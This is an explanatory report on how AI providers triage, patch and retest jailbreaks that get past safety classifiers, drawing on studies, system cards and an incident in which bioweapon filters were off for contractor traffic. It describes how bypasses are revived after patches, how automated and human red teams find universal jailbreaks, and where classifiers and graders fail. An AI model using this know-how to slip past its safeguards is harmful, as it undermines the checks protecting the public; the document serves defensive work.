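A severity score measures how dangerous a bypass is, but a provider also needs to know how long the fix will take. Suppose a team has to fix a CJS-3 bypass, which will take 20 days, and a CJS-2 bypass, which will take 2 days. It can work on only one at a time. Anthropic has not put a number on the difference between levels, so suppose each level is five times as serious as the one below. Until it is fixed, the CJS-3 bypass does 5 units of expected harm a day, and the CJS-2 bypass does 1.

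| Order of work | Harm from the CJS-3 bypass | Harm from the CJS-2 bypass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-3 first | 5 × 20 = 100 | 1 × 22 = 22 | 122 |
| CJS-2 first | 5 × 22 = 110 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 112 |

The team can reduce total harm by fixing the less serious bypass first, because this delays the other fix only briefly. The general rule is to divide each bypass's expected daily harm by the number of days its fix will take, and start with the highest result. The more serious bypass should still come first if it is harmful enough to outweigh its longer fix. For example, if the slow fix were for a CJS-4 bypass, with 25 units of harm a day, starting with it would lead to a total of 522 units, compared with 552 if the team fixed it second.

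The scores also don't reflect whether attackers are using the bypass. In software security, a separate system estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and many teams use it alongside the severity score. Nobody publishes similar estimates for jailbreaks. A provider can instead search its logs for requests that match the bypass, and move the bypass up the list if several unconnected accounts are sending them.

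The most important factor the four axes leave out is how easily an attacker can revive a bypass after a patch. A single prompt that a patch stops for good can score the same on all four axes as a bypass from a method that survives patches. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise the level if a jailbreak has no near-term fix, but this does not clearly cover a jailbreak that the provider can fix in a week but that returns two weeks later.

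Suppose each of these bypasses takes 5 days to patch. The single prompt exposes users for 5 days. Attackers need 10 days after each patch to find a working version of the other bypass, so it is open for 5 days out of every 15. Over 60 days, it exposes users for 20 days and needs four patches, which makes it four times as harmful as the single prompt and takes four times as much of the team's time.

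An old bypass can also survive because the developer never fixes it. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from FAR.AI, found that a publicly available jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past the new model's safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of attempts in every area tested. There is no sign that DeepSeek had patched this jailbreak, so it is an example of neglect rather than of a patched bypass working again. Still, nobody could have told from the jailbreak's score on the old model that it would also work on the new one.

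When a report arrives, a provider cannot know how easily attackers will revive the bypass, but it can find out before releasing the fix. It can apply a trial patch to a test copy of the system, run the method behind the bypass against that copy, and count the attempts needed to find a version that works. If this takes only a few attempts, the bypass should stay high on the priority list even after the original prompt has stopped working.

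The result also affects which fix to build. In the 60-day example, suppose a broader fix would stop the whole method but take 15 days to develop. If the provider builds only the broader fix, users are exposed for 15 days. If it has enough staff to work on both fixes at once, it can release the 5-day patch first, and users are exposed for only 5 days, because the broader fix is ready on day 15, just as the attackers find their next version.

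## Choosing and building the fix

A patch that takes 5 days is usually a different kind of change from one that takes 15. The quick one might be a filter rule and the slow one a retrained classifier. They also differ in how many attacks they stop, how many honest users they inconvenience and how easily the provider can undo them.

### The kinds of patch compared

The times in this table are rough, and they assume that the provider has already reproduced the bypass.

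| Patch | Time needed | What it stops | Side effects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter rule | Hours or less | Fixed wordings and formats | Blocks harmless text that happens to match | Delete the rule |
| System prompt | Hours or less | Attacks that the model can recognise from an instruction | Can change unrelated answers | Restore the old text |
| Classifier retraining | A day to several weeks | The bypass and many of its variants | More false positives, or worse detection of older threats | Go back to the previous version |
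| Model training | Often months | Potentially a whole family of bypasses | Refusals of harmless requests, less useful answers | Go back to the old model and lose its other improvements |
| Account action | Minutes | One user | Can lock out researchers or the victims of key theft | Restore the account |
| Withdrawal of a feature or model | Minutes to hours | Every use, harmful or not | All honest users lose it | Switch it back on |

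A classifier is usually the best place for an urgent fix that has to cover more than one wording. According to *JailbreaksOverTime*, retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, while a provider can update a separate classifier much more often. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) adds that changing a model's training can make it refuse too much and may still not stop unfamiliar jailbreaks. Providers can rely on the classifier until they train the next model, and save the bypasses they collect to use in that training.

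Some attacks also depend on ordinary software flaws, which can have quick and lasting fixes. The US government's CAISI combined several such flaws with a way of hijacking OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem within one business day. A multi-step attack fails if any one step is blocked, so the provider can choose whichever step is easiest to block.

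Withdrawing a model works even when nobody understands the bypass yet, but it disrupts honest users more than any other option. A provider can reduce the disruption by withdrawing only part of the model, such as its help with one dangerous subject.

### Building a patch from one example

A bypass report may contain only one working prompt. A classifier trained on that prompt alone may learn its wording and miss the next version. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way to learn more from each example in *Rapid Response*.

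Suppose a cook shows the hospital kitchen a prompt that got the recipe for lemon tart out of its chatbot. The kitchen would then take these steps:

1. Confirm that the prompt works, and save it.
2. Have a language model work out the prompt's strategy and write a thousand prompts that use it to ask for other desserts.
3. Train the classifier to block these prompts and to let through a similar number of ordinary requests about soup and fish.
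4. Test the new classifier on bypasses and ordinary requests that it did not train on.

Peng and colleagues tried this with six known jailbreak methods and three models: GPT-4o and two small open ones. A classifier screened prompts before they reached each model. For every method, the researchers had another language model attempt 1,000 variants and compared five ways of using the results.

| Defence | How it uses the examples and variants |
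|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains the existing classifier on them |
| Filter rules | Has a language model write text patterns that match them |
| Similarity model | Trains a simple statistical model on numerical summaries of the prompts |
| Examples for comparison | Gives the classifier the five known jailbreaks most like each new prompt |
| Added reminder | Attaches text to the user's prompt that steers the model away from harmful answers |

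The researchers then tested the defences against two kinds of attack. Familiar attacks used the same method with different harmful requests. Shifted attacks altered the method, as an attacker might after noticing a patch.

The retrained classifier did best. After training on one example of each attack method, it had cut the average attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for familiar attacks and more than 15 for shifted ones. With those reductions, an attack that used to work half the time would work about once in 480 tries if familiar and once in 30 if shifted. Someone who copies the old prompt would probably give up, but an attacker with software can make 30 tries in minutes.

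Filter rules also worked well against familiar attacks, cutting their success rate more than 15-fold after one example. They lost much more of their effect against shifted attacks than the retrained classifier did, as one would expect of a defence that matches text.

Most of the benefit of retraining came from the variants. When the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the single example, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12 percent of the time on average. With the full set of variants, the success rate fell to about 1.3 percent. Replacing the weakest variant-writing model with the strongest cut the success rate by only about 40 percent, so a provider in a hurry should probably generate more variants before looking for a better model to write them. Many of the variants were poor imitations of the original attack, but the full set was still useful.

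All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests, though the researchers considered the increases acceptable. The retrained classifier added the fewest refusals. That result may slightly overstate its performance, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of chatbot conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier had probably not been trained on this collection before, so some of its improvement may have come from adapting to it.

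The experiment is two years old and did not test an attacker who reacts to the patch. The researchers seem to have prepared the shifted attacks in advance, and they warn that someone who knew how the defence worked might design an attack around it.

### Keeping a classifier up to date

A classifier can also get worse without anyone changing it. The dataset in *JailbreaksOverTime* contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real conversations. The researchers had to simulate daily use for most of the jailbreaks, so they sampled prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website, favouring those with many votes or rapid gains in votes.

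When a detector was trained on the first month of data and not updated, the share of jailbreaks it missed grew from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent over the next nine months.

Paying people to label every new prompt would be far too expensive, so the researchers had the detector label each week's prompts. They retrained the detector every week, adding these labels to the training data as if they were all correct. The table shows the share of jailbreaks the detector missed over the whole period while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of harmless requests.

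| How the researchers updated the detector | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| No updates after the first month | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with correct labels | 0.3% |

The detector could train itself to catch jailbreaks it would otherwise have missed because the jailbreaks changed slowly. April's prompts were similar enough to March's for the detector to catch them, and training on April's prompts prepared it for May's.

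The method did worse when it started with only one week of human labels. The self-trained detector could not get its false positive rate down to 0.1 percent. At a false positive rate of 0.3 percent, it missed 2.7 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2 percent for a detector with correct labels. When the researchers also retrained it monthly instead of weekly, it missed 4.4 percent, hardly better than not updating at all.

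The self-trained detector also failed against sudden changes in attack method. When researchers tested it on two automated attacks that were absent from the data, it caught only 10 and 14 percent of the prompts that drew harmful answers. Missed jailbreaks are added to the training data with the label "harmless", so self-training could make the detector more confident in its mistakes.

To find unfamiliar jailbreaks, the researchers built a second system, which starts from prompts that have already drawn a harmful answer. It separates the jailbreak from the request, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether these get harmful answers too. The system caught 51 percent of the successful prompts from one of the two new methods and 79 percent from the other. It also wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless inputs, which the researchers thought might be too many for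 automatic retraining. They suggest using it to alert human analysts to possible new threats.

A provider facing determined attackers would probably see higher error rates than these. The study covered only single-message jailbreaks that people had written to work with any request, and it assumed that attackers were not trying to get past the detector.

### Updating classifiers in live products

At least one company now runs much of this process automatically. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has updated the classifier in its safety product since April 2026.

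An update starts when Sangfor's staff confirm that the classifier is missing something and gather at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Software then writes around 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless (five hours), checks and selects them (three hours), and retrains the classifier (six hours). The total is 16 hours, but two of the six updates the paper examines needed another round of training, which brought them to 24 hours. The same work took Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours by hand. Neither the automated nor the manual times seem to include noticing the threat or reviewing the new version before release.

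From April to June, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the training conversations are weak in such languages, so after two failed attempts the system passed the problem to people.

The training data includes harmless conversations that closely resemble the harmful ones. One update, for example, trained the classifier to block requests that facilitate gambling. If all the harmless examples had been about other subjects, the classifier could have learned to block any mention of gambling. Sangfor's software therefore generated harmless requests on the same subject, such as requests for material that discourages gambling.

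The software also checks which kind of mistake the old classifier makes. Before the gambling update, the classifier caught 43 percent of the harmful requests in a test set and wrongly blocked 18 percent of the harmless ones. Afterwards it caught 99 percent and wrongly blocked 1.5 percent. With one style of jailbreak, the old classifier already caught 97 percent of harmful requests, but it also blocked 67 percent of harmless ones. The update left detection almost unchanged and reduced the false positives to 1.7 percent. A patch can therefore make a classifier block fewer harmless requests, at least among those that resemble the attack. Each test set covered a single threat, so these results don't show how often the classifier blocks ordinary users.

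An update can also make a classifier forget what it learned. Sangfor avoids this by training each version from the same starting model on the examples it has kept from every previous update. If an update goes wrong, the company can go back to the previous version, and none of the bad training carries over. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes a solution that requires less training. It trains a small separate classifier for each new threat, leaves the existing ones alone, and updates only the part that routes each request to a classifier.

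Ming and colleagues also tested the final version on jailbreaks reproduced from three published attacks and kept out of training. The original classifier had scored between 71 and 82 on these attacks, and the final version scored between 92 and 97, on a scale where 100 is perfect and both missed attacks and false positives lower the score. This is better evidence than the results on Sangfor's own traffic, though several of the researchers work for the company. The system handles only single requests or exchanges, so it would not learn to stop a jailbreak that builds up over a long conversation.

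Sangfor requires human confirmation at the start of every update, partly because attackers might otherwise feed the system misleading examples. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) also limits automated updates. Its developers mostly edit a written list of permitted and forbidden purposes instead of retraining the classifier. Software can propose changes to a draft of the list but cannot alter the version in use, and each change has to pass tests on separate examples.

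*GuardrailAgent* (2026) removes people from the process entirely. Every week or month, it searches for public collections of jailbreaks, judges their quality by their popularity, and adds their contents to its records. This saves labour, but a popular collection can still have bad labels. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, the researchers sorted 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from one public dataset by hand and with keyword searches, and kept only about a third. A human check at the start takes Sangfor two hours per threat, which seems worth spending to avoid this problem.

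### Classifiers that work in stages

A provider can also catch more jailbreaks by changing how its classifiers work together. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a system that runs a check using very little compute on every exchange, and a check using more compute on only the suspicious ones.

The first check is a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal signals as it writes its answer. The model already produces these signals, so the probe adds almost no compute. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier evaluates the request and answer together, and the system uses the combined score from both checks to determine whether to block the exchange.

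In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. So only about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe passed on would have ended in a refusal. A provider patching a new bypass can therefore make the first stage more sensitive to it without blocking every exchange it flags. The main drawback is that the second stage has to check more exchanges.

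Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the new system with the company's first one, which added 23.7 percent to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to refusals of harmless requests. The new system adds about 1 percent to computing costs. The improvement in refusals is smaller in a closer comparison. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier design, which refused 0.073 percent of real traffic. The new system refuses 0.05 percent, about a third less. The savings in computing are much clearer, since the new system takes less than a twentieth as much computing to run as that version.

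Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious bypass, and it was not universal. This is encouraging, but one bypass is too few for a reliable comparison. At the rate at which red-teamers had broken the earlier design, they would have found 3.7 on average. If serious bypasses turn up independently, the chance of finding one or none at that rate is

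e<sup>−3.7</sup> × (1 + 3.7) = 12 percent.

So the new system is probably harder to break, though luck could explain the result.

The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about bounty results. In a bounty on an earlier two-stage version, participants found no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all the questions. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version using automated tools and a lot of effort.

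A probe reads the internal signals of one particular model, so a company has to train a new probe for each model it releases and cannot simply carry over a patch made for an earlier one. A separate classifier that reads text is easier to move between models.

### The safety margin and its price

A provider can strengthen a classifier without retraining it by lowering the score at which it blocks requests. Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 for harmless to 100 for dangerous, and blocks anything that scores 70 or more. A dangerous request would normally score 90, but a jailbreak disguises it so that it scores 55 and isn't blocked. If the provider lowers the threshold to 40, the classifier blocks the disguised request, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70.

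Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin of this kind than any previous model, knowing that this would frustrate users. The margin also protects against some undiscovered jailbreaks, because an attacker has to disguise a dangerous request much better to get it through.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) shows how much a broad block can hinder harmless use. The company launched the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked. People who asked about their lab results or symptoms could get an answer from a less capable model instead, so false positives did less harm, but they still did some. Anthropic then spent several weeks consulting experts, rewriting the classifier's rules to describe the allowed uses in more detail, and retraining the classifier. In August it released the new version, which reduced switches to the weaker model by about 85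 percent in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The same reasoning can apply to a patch. A provider can lower the classifier's threshold as soon as it confirms a serious bypass, then raise it again after retraining the classifier to tell the bypass from harmless requests.

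Whether a patch is worth the extra false positives depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A patch raises the share of harmful requests the classifier detects from 50 to 90 percent, and the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags from 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

| Each day | Before the patch | After the patch | Change |
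|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 50 | 90 | 40 more |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 20,000 more |

The patch raises the share of harmful requests blocked by 40 percentage points and the share of harmless requests blocked by only 0.2, but harmless requests are so much more common that it blocks 500 more of them for each additional harmful one it stops. If each false positive wastes two minutes of somebody's time, stopping one more harmful request takes up nearly 17 hours. That is worth it if the request would have helped somebody make a biological weapon, but not if it would have produced a rude poem.

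The balance changes if the bypass becomes popular. Suppose a forum post raises the number of harmful requests to 10,000 a day. The same patch now stops 4,000 more of them and still blocks about 20,000 more harmless requests, or five for each harmful one. A patch can therefore be well worth having in the week after a bypass spreads but not a month later, so providers should check whether it is still worth keeping once the traffic has died down.

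The count of stopped requests can also exaggerate the benefit. If all 100 harmful requests come from one attacker who needs only one answer, that attacker still succeeds after the patch reduces the number that get through from 50 to 10. The patch does much more good if the requests come from 100 people who each try once, because 40 fewer people get an answer.

Providers don't always have to choose between more detection and fewer false positives, since Sangfor's updates improved both. But careful retraining takes time, and a provider responding to a new threat may have to accept more false positives at first. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a statement about classifiers that restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models. The spokesperson said users might see more false positives "as we refine these classifiers to respond to new threats".

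### Narrow and broad fixes

A narrow fix blocks one prompt or a small group of similar ones. It is quick to build and test and affects few honest users. A broad fix addresses the weakness the prompts exploit, so an attacker who reruns the method that produced them will have more trouble finding one that works.

After US and British government testers developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges to get them past Anthropic's classifiers, the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than block only that jailbreak. Universal jailbreaks often exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one broad fix might also stop some that nobody has reported.

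Broad fixes are slower and can go wrong in more ways. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers. It also admitted that the jailbreaks it learned of privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. It didn't say whether broad fixes caused the delays, but a company that tests major changes this thoroughly will find it hard to make them quickly.

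The choice also depends on who is using the bypass. Many users may only be copying a prompt from a forum, and a narrow fix will stop most of them, at least until someone posts a new version. If a provider sees many accounts in its logs sending the same text, a filter rule may stop most of the abuse within hours. If it sees a few accounts sending hundreds of variations, the rule will probably achieve little, and the provider should start on the classifier at once.

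The side effects of narrow fixes add up, even if each fix seems harmless on its own. Suppose a provider that handles ten million requests a day adds a filter rule for each new bypass, and each rule wrongly blocks one harmless request in 20,000. One rule would block 500 harmless requests a day, which few people would notice. Fifty rules could block 25,000, more than the broad patch in the earlier example added, and would still miss most rewordings. Some of the rules would also target prompts that no longer work on the current model.

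A provider can prevent this by giving every filter rule an expiry date. On that date, it can remove the rule from a test copy of the system and try the old bypass again. If a retrained classifier now blocks the bypass, the provider can delete the rule.

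## Testing whether the fix holds

A provider cannot tell from a patch's design how well it will work, so it has to attack its own fix before attackers do. A full retest has six steps, and a patch that fails an early step should go back to its builders before anyone starts the later ones.

| Step | What the provider does | What can still be wrong if it stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | Sends the reported bypass again | The patch may recognise only that wording |
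| 2. Variants | Sends new versions made by the same method | A different method may exploit the same weakness |
| 3. Fresh search | Has a red team attack the patched system by any method | The patch may work by refusing nearly everything |
| 4. Harmless requests | Counts how many the patch blocks | Some products may be running without the patch |
| 5. Every product surface | Repeats the tests wherever anyone can reach the model | A later update may undo the fix |
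| 6. Regression test | Reruns the tests after each change | Attackers may have methods that the tests do not include |

A product surface is any route to the model, such as an app, an API or another company's cloud platform. Anthropic's figure of over 99 percent for its retrained Fable 5 classifier comes from the replay and perhaps the variants, so it doesn't cover the other steps.

### Replaying the reported bypass

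The provider should first replay the bypass on the old version of the system, with the same software and settings it will use on the new one. A failed replay on the new version is evidence about the patch only if the bypass still works on the old one. If it fails on the old version, the fault is probably in the test. Somebody may have copied the prompt wrongly, or the provider's monitoring may have banned the test account.

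This check matters most when the provider has to rebuild a method from a report's description. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published jailbreak methods, including five that they rebuilt twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code to consult. On average, the versions made from the paper alone succeeded 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 86.3 percent for those made with the code. A provider that rebuilds a method from a written report may therefore test its patch against a weaker attack than the one in circulation. It can ask the finder for the original software, or at least check that its copy works as well on the unpatched system as the finder said the original did.

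The provider should also record which layer stopped the replay. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), persistent expert testers could get past the model's own training on biological misuse, but a separate classifier caught the high-priority jailbreaks. The system as a whole passed because of the classifier, so the same jailbreaks might work for anyone who could reach the model without going through one.

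### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the provider replays the bypass 300 times and it never works. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the formula for an attacker's failed rechecks applies here too. The 95 percent upper bound is the success rate at which 300 independent trials would all fail only 5 percent of the time:

1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> = 1.0 percent.

If every trial is clean, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Thirty clean trials give a bound of about 10 percent, and 3,000 give a bound of 0.1 percent. A single success among the 300 trials would raise the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

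The chance that a bypass with a 1 percent success rate works at least once in 50 independent tries is

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> = 39 percent.

So after 300 clean trials, the provider still can't rule out a bypass that gives an attacker with 50 tries a two in five chance of succeeding. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the provider would have to show that the success rate per try is below about 0.1 percent, which takes around 2,900 clean trials. Meeting the same 5 percent target takes about 58 clean trials for every try the provider expects the attacker to make. Against software that makes 10,000 tries, that comes to more than half a million trials.

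At some point, limiting the attacker's tries takes less work than running more tests. If monitoring bans an account after 20 failed attempts, a bypass that works 1 percent of the time has only an 18 percent chance of working before the ban. But an attacker with a hundred accounts gets 20 tries on each, so the limit helps only if the provider can also link the accounts.

### When trials are not independent

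These calculations can be badly wrong if the trials resemble each other. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 wordings sent ten times each. If each wording either always works or never works, the repeats add nothing, and the provider has in effect run 30 trials. It can then conclude only that fewer than about 10 percent of wordings work, rather than fewer than about 1 percent. Repeats also add little if the provider sets the model to give the most predictable answer each time, because the same prompt will then get nearly the same reply.

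The attacker's chances also depend on how the 1 percent success rate is spread across wordings. Every wording might work one time in a hundred, or one wording in a hundred might work every time and the rest never. An attacker who sends a single wording 50 times has a 39 percent chance of at least one success in the first case, but only a 1 percent chance in the second. Sending 50 different wordings gives about a 39 percent chance in either case, but in the second case an attacker who finds a working wording can use it for every later request.

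Attack software that revises each attempt based on the last reply may do better on its fiftieth try than on its first, so 39 percent may be too low for it.

Sometimes a single condition affects every trial. If the provider runs all 300 trials in one afternoon, on one server and with one group of settings, it has tested the system only under those conditions. Spreading the trials across days, servers and settings would be a better test. The provider should report the number of methods and wordings as well as the number of attempts, because 3,000 attempts without a success are much stronger evidence that the fix holds if they used 1,000 wordings than if they used ten.

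### When the grader is wrong

A grader that misses real successes makes a patch look better than it is. Suppose the grader recognises only half of the real successes and never mistakes a failure for a success. After 300 trials with no recorded success, the upper bound on the recorded rate is 1 percent, so the upper bound on the true rate is 2 percent. A bypass that works 2 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of working at least once in 50 tries, compared with 39 percent for one that works 1 percent of the time.

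Wrongly counting failures as successes has the opposite effect. If the grader does this 2 percent of the time, it will report about six successes in 300 trials even if the patch has stopped the bypass completely. The chance of a clean run would be

0.98<sup>300</sup> = 0.2 percent,

so the provider would almost never see one, however good its patch was.

People can catch false successes by reading the few answers that the grader flags, but missed successes are harder to find among hundreds of apparent failures. To estimate how many the grader misses, the provider can run the bypass on the old version of the system, where it still works. It can then collect 100 answers that people have confirmed as harmful and count how many the grader recognises. If the grader recognises 95, the bound for 300 clean trials rises only from 1 percent to about 1.05 percent. The grader may do worse on the vague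 or partial answers that a patched system tends to give, so people should still read a sample of the apparent failures.

Grader problems can also make it look as if a model has a new weakness. On one of OpenAI's tests of hateful content, the share of acceptable answers fell from 94.3 percent for GPT-5.4 to 86.8 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing prohibited content. Its policies allow such translations, so a team that trusted the score might have patched a model that was behaving correctly.

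### Variants and other methods

A provider that trained its patch on variants of the reported bypass needs new variants for the test. If the same language model writes both sets, they may share patterns typical of that model, and the patch may detect those patterns instead of the bypass method. It is safer to have a different model, or people who have not seen the training set, write the test variants.

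Even good variants cover only one method, and success rates can vary widely between methods. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 methods against ten models, using the same harmful requests and the same grader. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the methods succeeded 29.5 percent of the time on average, but the rates for single methods ranged from 0 to 94 percent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average was only 9 percent. Half of the methods never worked on it, but one succeeded 82 percent of the time.

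A tester who used only one of the methods that never worked would have concluded that GPT-OSS-120B was almost immune to jailbreaks. The average would also have been misleading, because an attacker can pick the method that works best. Providers should therefore report the worst result as well as the average, and test a patch against several unrelated methods even if the reported jailbreak used only one.

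These models are old, and the success rates would probably be lower on current ones. The spread between methods is more useful, especially because the best kind of search also differed from one model to another. A set of tests that exposes one model's weaknesses may therefore miss those of its successor.

### Searching again from scratch

In a fresh search, the provider gives a red team the patched system and the attacker's original goal, and lets the team choose its methods. If the kitchen has patched its chatbot against a trick for getting the lemon tart recipe, it would ask a few inventive cooks to get any dessert recipe any way they like. The kitchen should record how many attempts and hours they needed, since a patch that raises the time needed from one hour to 40 is useful even if the cooks eventually succeed.

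Testers outside the company often run the best fresh searches for jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards before OpenAI released the model in April 2026. According to OpenAI's system card, the Institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent.

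OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards. The Institute could not verify whether the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. The card does not report a later, successful retest by the Institute.

OpenAI also hired outside red teams to attack its cyber safeguards, and it reports that the final launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak these teams had found and verified. In the card, OpenAI does not say the same about the Institute's jailbreaks. The test also only replayed known jailbreaks, which is much easier to pass than another six hours of attack by the people who broke the previous version.

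The configuration problem left outsiders with no independent evidence of whether OpenAI's fix was weak. To catch some problems of this kind before testing begins, the provider could give testers a harmless request that only the new configuration blocks. For example, the kitchen could make its patched chatbot refuse to discuss an invented dish called Tuesday pudding. If the testers' copy discusses it, they know they have the wrong version.

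### What an automated red team adds

Running a new bug bounty after every patch would be too slow for most patch cycles, but software can now do much of the same testing in time. In the October 2026 comparison, Anthropic's automated red team matched or beat the best bounty submission against the company's biological weapons classifiers in all 24 pairs of question and classifier. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for a bounty.

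Luck is an unlikely explanation for the 24 results. They are not independent, because the same software faced the same eight questions with each of the three generations of classifiers. But even if each question counts only once, software that was as likely as people to win each one would win all eight only one time in 256.

A provider can therefore run a new automated search for jailbreaks after building a patch and before releasing it. Well-resourced attackers may have similar software, so a provider that retests only with human testers may overestimate how long its patch will last.

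How far the result applies to attackers depends on how many requests the software made, what it cost to run and whether it had any inside knowledge of the classifiers. Anthropic has not yet published these details, though it plans a longer account. An attacker who has to replace a banned account every 20 attempts might also need far longer than 48 hours, or might give up.

The scores are also relative. If the best human answer to a question contained 20 percent of the dangerous details and the software's answer contained 25 percent, the software would win, but neither answer would be much use for making a weapon. So the 23 wins do not show that the software found a universal jailbreak, or that an attacker could get complete answers. They also come only from biology, and the software might do better or worse against safeguards for cyberattacks.

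The software competed only with the people who entered the bounties, so the comparison also doesn't show that it is better than the best human experts. Before this result came out, the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded from the company's August 2026 risk report that the UK's AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Competing against the Institute's experts would be a harder test for the software. For the most serious bypasses, a provider should use both the software and human experts if it can, because they may miss different things.

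### Testing harmless requests

A system that refuses everything would pass all the tests so far, so the provider also has to measure how the patch affects honest users. It can run the patch on ordinary harmless traffic to see how often it will interrupt people overall, and on harmless requests that closely resemble the bypass to see whether the patch blocks only harmful requests or also ones that look like them.

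Testing for false positives takes a larger sample than testing against attacks, because there are so many honest users. If the patch blocks none of 300 ordinary requests, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which would mean 100,000 wrongly blocked requests a day on a service that handles ten million harmless ones. To show that the patch wrongly blocks fewer than 1,000 a day, the provider would need to test about 30,000 ordinary requests with no false positives.

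Past conversations are a good source of realistic requests. Before it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. A program then labelled the new replies, and OpenAI used the labels to estimate how often the model would produce prohibited content. A provider could use the same method to count refusals before and after a patch. OpenAI warns that the method is experimental and that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. One likely reason is that people would have asked different questions if the earlier answers had been different.

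A patch often hurts specialists most, but past traffic may contain few examples of their work. So OpenAI asked a group of cybersecurity advisers which legitimate tasks its safeguards might block. The advisers thought many kinds of authorised research should remain available, such as reproducing a crash in software the researcher owns or checking that a fix works. A provider can turn such a list into test requests and run them after every patch to its cyber safeguards.

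When a patch loosens a safeguard, the provider has to check whether harmful requests now get through. Before Anthropic released the biology classifier that let Fable 5 answer more harmless questions, it checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and sensitive research. A provider should test both harmful and harmless requests, even when it means to change how it treats only one kind.

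### Testing every product surface

A patch protects only the products that run it. Suppose the hospital's dessert chatbot is available on a kitchen tablet, in an app for the wards, and on a computer where new cooks practise. If the hospital updates and tests only the tablet, a cook with the old app can still get the recipe for lemon tart.

Anthropic sells its models through its own platform and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Its February 2026 report describes a system that regularly sends identical test prompts to all three and checks that they block the same content. This can reveal a classifier that is missing, out of date or wrongly configured on one platform. Such a failure is serious because people can then get prohibited answers without a jailbreak. Anthropic says it would treat an outage of its output classifiers, if harmful questions were answered during it, as somewhat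 worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available.

These tests measure whether the platforms agree, so they cannot show that a patch works. If a new bypass gets past the classifiers on all three platforms, the results will still match. The provider therefore has to include recently patched bypasses in the test prompts and check that every platform blocks them.

The tests also cover only the surfaces on the provider's list. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from the outside contractors who talk to its models and rate their answers. Around 50,000 people had access, and they had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Most of the contractors could hold open conversations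 instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which turned off the blocking. It also turned off the logging, so the traffic never reached any system that might have raised an alarm. Anthropic published its February report, which describes the tests on three platforms, while this gap was open. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms in that report as a place where misuse could happen. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

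After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model read everything people had typed on these platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

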